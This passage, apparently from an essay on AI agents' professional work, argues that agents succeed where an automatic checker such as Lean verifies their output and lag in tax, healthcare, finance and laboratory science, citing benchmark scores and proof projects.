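- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
- Several checkers, some by outside programmers, accepted the proof.

Using several checkers was a sensible precaution. In September Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) revealed a bug that made Lean 4.33.1 show a bogus, very short proof as checked. Sutherland compiled the Riemann proof with the same version. Different people wrote the checkers in different programming languages, so the checkers are unlikely to share a bug, and all of them accepted the Riemann proof.

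Mathematicians know that the proof is correct but can't yet explain why it works. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI models. It reduces the hypothesis to 13 further claims but doesn't prove any of them outright. A company would be in a similar position to the mathematicians if it had a program that passed every test but that nobody on its staff understood.

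### Professional work without a checker

Anthropic ran the Fermat project on an internal model it describes as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 passes 9.6% of its attempts on DAYJOB: Tax, a test of professional tax work.

The test comes from Surge AI, which supplies AI companies with training data. Its 50 assignments cover individuals, partnerships, estates and international tax, and include 1,789 files, or about 36 per assignment. An agent has to search the client's records, spot issues the client may have missed and produce reliable work. To pass, it must earn at least 95% of the points in a rubric, a list of things that good work should contain. Claude Sonnet 5.5 does best, at 10.8%.

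Surge's leaderboard doesn't show how long the assignments would take a tax professional or how often one would reach the 95% mark. The work may take hours or weeks, and some accountants would surely fail too. The test therefore shows that agents are unreliable at this work, but not how they compare with people.

Surge runs similar tests in other fields. The table shows two models that took all six:

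| Type of work | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics | 80.0% | 81.6% |
| Healthcare | 48.3% | 28.4% |
| Judgement in software engineering | 45.6% | 31.1% |
| Finance | 42.5% | 37.3% |
| Spreadsheets | 30.3% | 22.9% |
| Tax | 9.2% | 4.8% |

The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the tests differ in difficulty and may have different pass marks. But both models do far better in mathematics than in anything else, which fits the checkability hypothesis.

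More surprisingly, Opus 5.5 does about as well on the 60 software tasks as it does in finance and healthcare. These tasks require an agent to choose how to structure a system, notice hidden risks and recognise when working code is still the wrong code to release. This suggests that agents' advantage in software is limited to the parts of the work that tests can check.

AI research shows the same split within a single project. In the trials that AI as Normal Technology describes, agents had six days to answer the main question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors graded the results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports that the agents completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the question. Differences between models or fields can't explain the gap, because the same agents did both kinds of work on the same project.

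### Could something else explain the low scores?

Strict grading explains part of the tax result. Suppose an assignment has 40 items worth one point each, so an agent can miss two and still pass. An agent that gets each item right 88% of the time would pass about 13% of its attempts, slightly more than Sonnet 5.5 does. If it got each item right 97% of the time, it would pass about 88% of its attempts. The agents may be doing much better work than a score of 10.8% suggests.

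However, agents do well in mathematics even though grading is strict there too, since one wrong step ruins a whole proof. The difference is that Lean shows an agent each mistake in time to fix it, whereas nothing warns an agent working on a tax return that it has overlooked a foreign bank account.

Training data is harder to rule out as an explanation. Models have surely read a great deal of tax law, but real clients' files with an expert's finished work attached are mostly private. But people have also written relatively little Lean. The Fermat proof is more than five times the size of Mathlib. An AI company can make up for the shortage by having a model attempt thousands of theorems and training it on the proofs that Lean accepts. A good checker therefore helps create training data, so the two explanations are difficult to separate.

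Missing context is another possible cause. An accountant who has known a client for ten years would remember things that aren't in any file. The tax agents receive the client's files but have to work out which ones matter. Surge also tests whether agents can follow a 100-page company handbook while using the company's software, and the best model passes 52.3% of the time, so agents evidently have trouble using information even when they have it.

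Agents may also read documents badly. The best score on Surge's spreadsheet test is 38.3%, and the best on a test of professional PDF documents is 35%. Poor reading probably lowers agents' tax scores somewhat, but it can't be the main reason those scores differ between models. Gemini 4 Argon leads the spreadsheet test but passes only 3.2% of its tax attempts, and Sonnet 5.5, which leads in tax, does worse on spreadsheets.

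Weak tools seem to matter less, at least for routine office work. Fable 5.1 completes 77.4% of the tasks in a simulated start-up company that Surge built. That is close to the best scores in research mathematics, although the office tasks are presumably much easier for people.

### Results that count against the hypothesis

A checker isn't enough by itself. Peng's agents already had Lean when their early attempts at Fermat failed. Anthropic reports that in an earlier attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, Claude found a new partial result but couldn't prove the hypothesis, although it could use Lean then too. The organisation of the work later changed for Fermat, and probably both the model and the mathematical ideas changed for the Riemann hypothesis. Similarly, a clear test didn't help Carlini's agents with Linux until he found a way to divide the work.

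Scores in healthcare and finance are rising quickly, even though no program can prove that a treatment plan or a credit decision is right. Opus 5.5 scored 48.3% in healthcare and 42.5% in finance, up from 22% and 23.8% for Opus 5. OpenAI's models made similar gains. GPT-6 Astra scored 28.4% and 37.3%, up from 4.4% and 11.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

One possible reason is that experts can turn their judgement into rubrics, and AI companies can train models on work that meets them. If so, the amount of checkable work grows whenever somebody writes down what good work looks like. But a rubric is much less reliable than Lean, because an agent can satisfy every item and still give bad advice if the expert who wrote the rubric forgot something important.

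This suggests a weaker version of the hypothesis, that agents can do useful professional work without a perfect checker but are much more likely to let a mistake through over a long project. The rising scores don't contradict this, because Surge's tests score finished assignments and don't measure how agents would do on a weeks-long project.

### When nature does the checking

Laboratory science has a different problem, which is that testing can become the bottleneck. An experiment can show that an idea is wrong, but it may take days, cost a lot and give an unclear result. If agents suggest ideas faster than a laboratory can test them, the extra ideas have to wait.

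As in AI research, slow tests make an agent's judgement more important. Suppose 2% of its ideas work. If it can test one every half hour, it will try 96 ideas in 48 hours, with an 86% chance of finding at least one that works. If each test takes three days because cells have to grow, and the agent runs one test at a time, it can try only seven ideas in three weeks, and the chance drops to 13%. To get back to 86%, about 24% of its ideas would have to work.

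A laboratory can run many tests at once, but each one uses materials, equipment and usually somebody's time. A negative result may mean only that a sample was contaminated, so a person may have to repeat the experiment before the agent can learn anything from it. METR estimated a very short time horizon for making coffee, which suggests that the agent can't easily do this physical work itself, although the estimate was for an older model.
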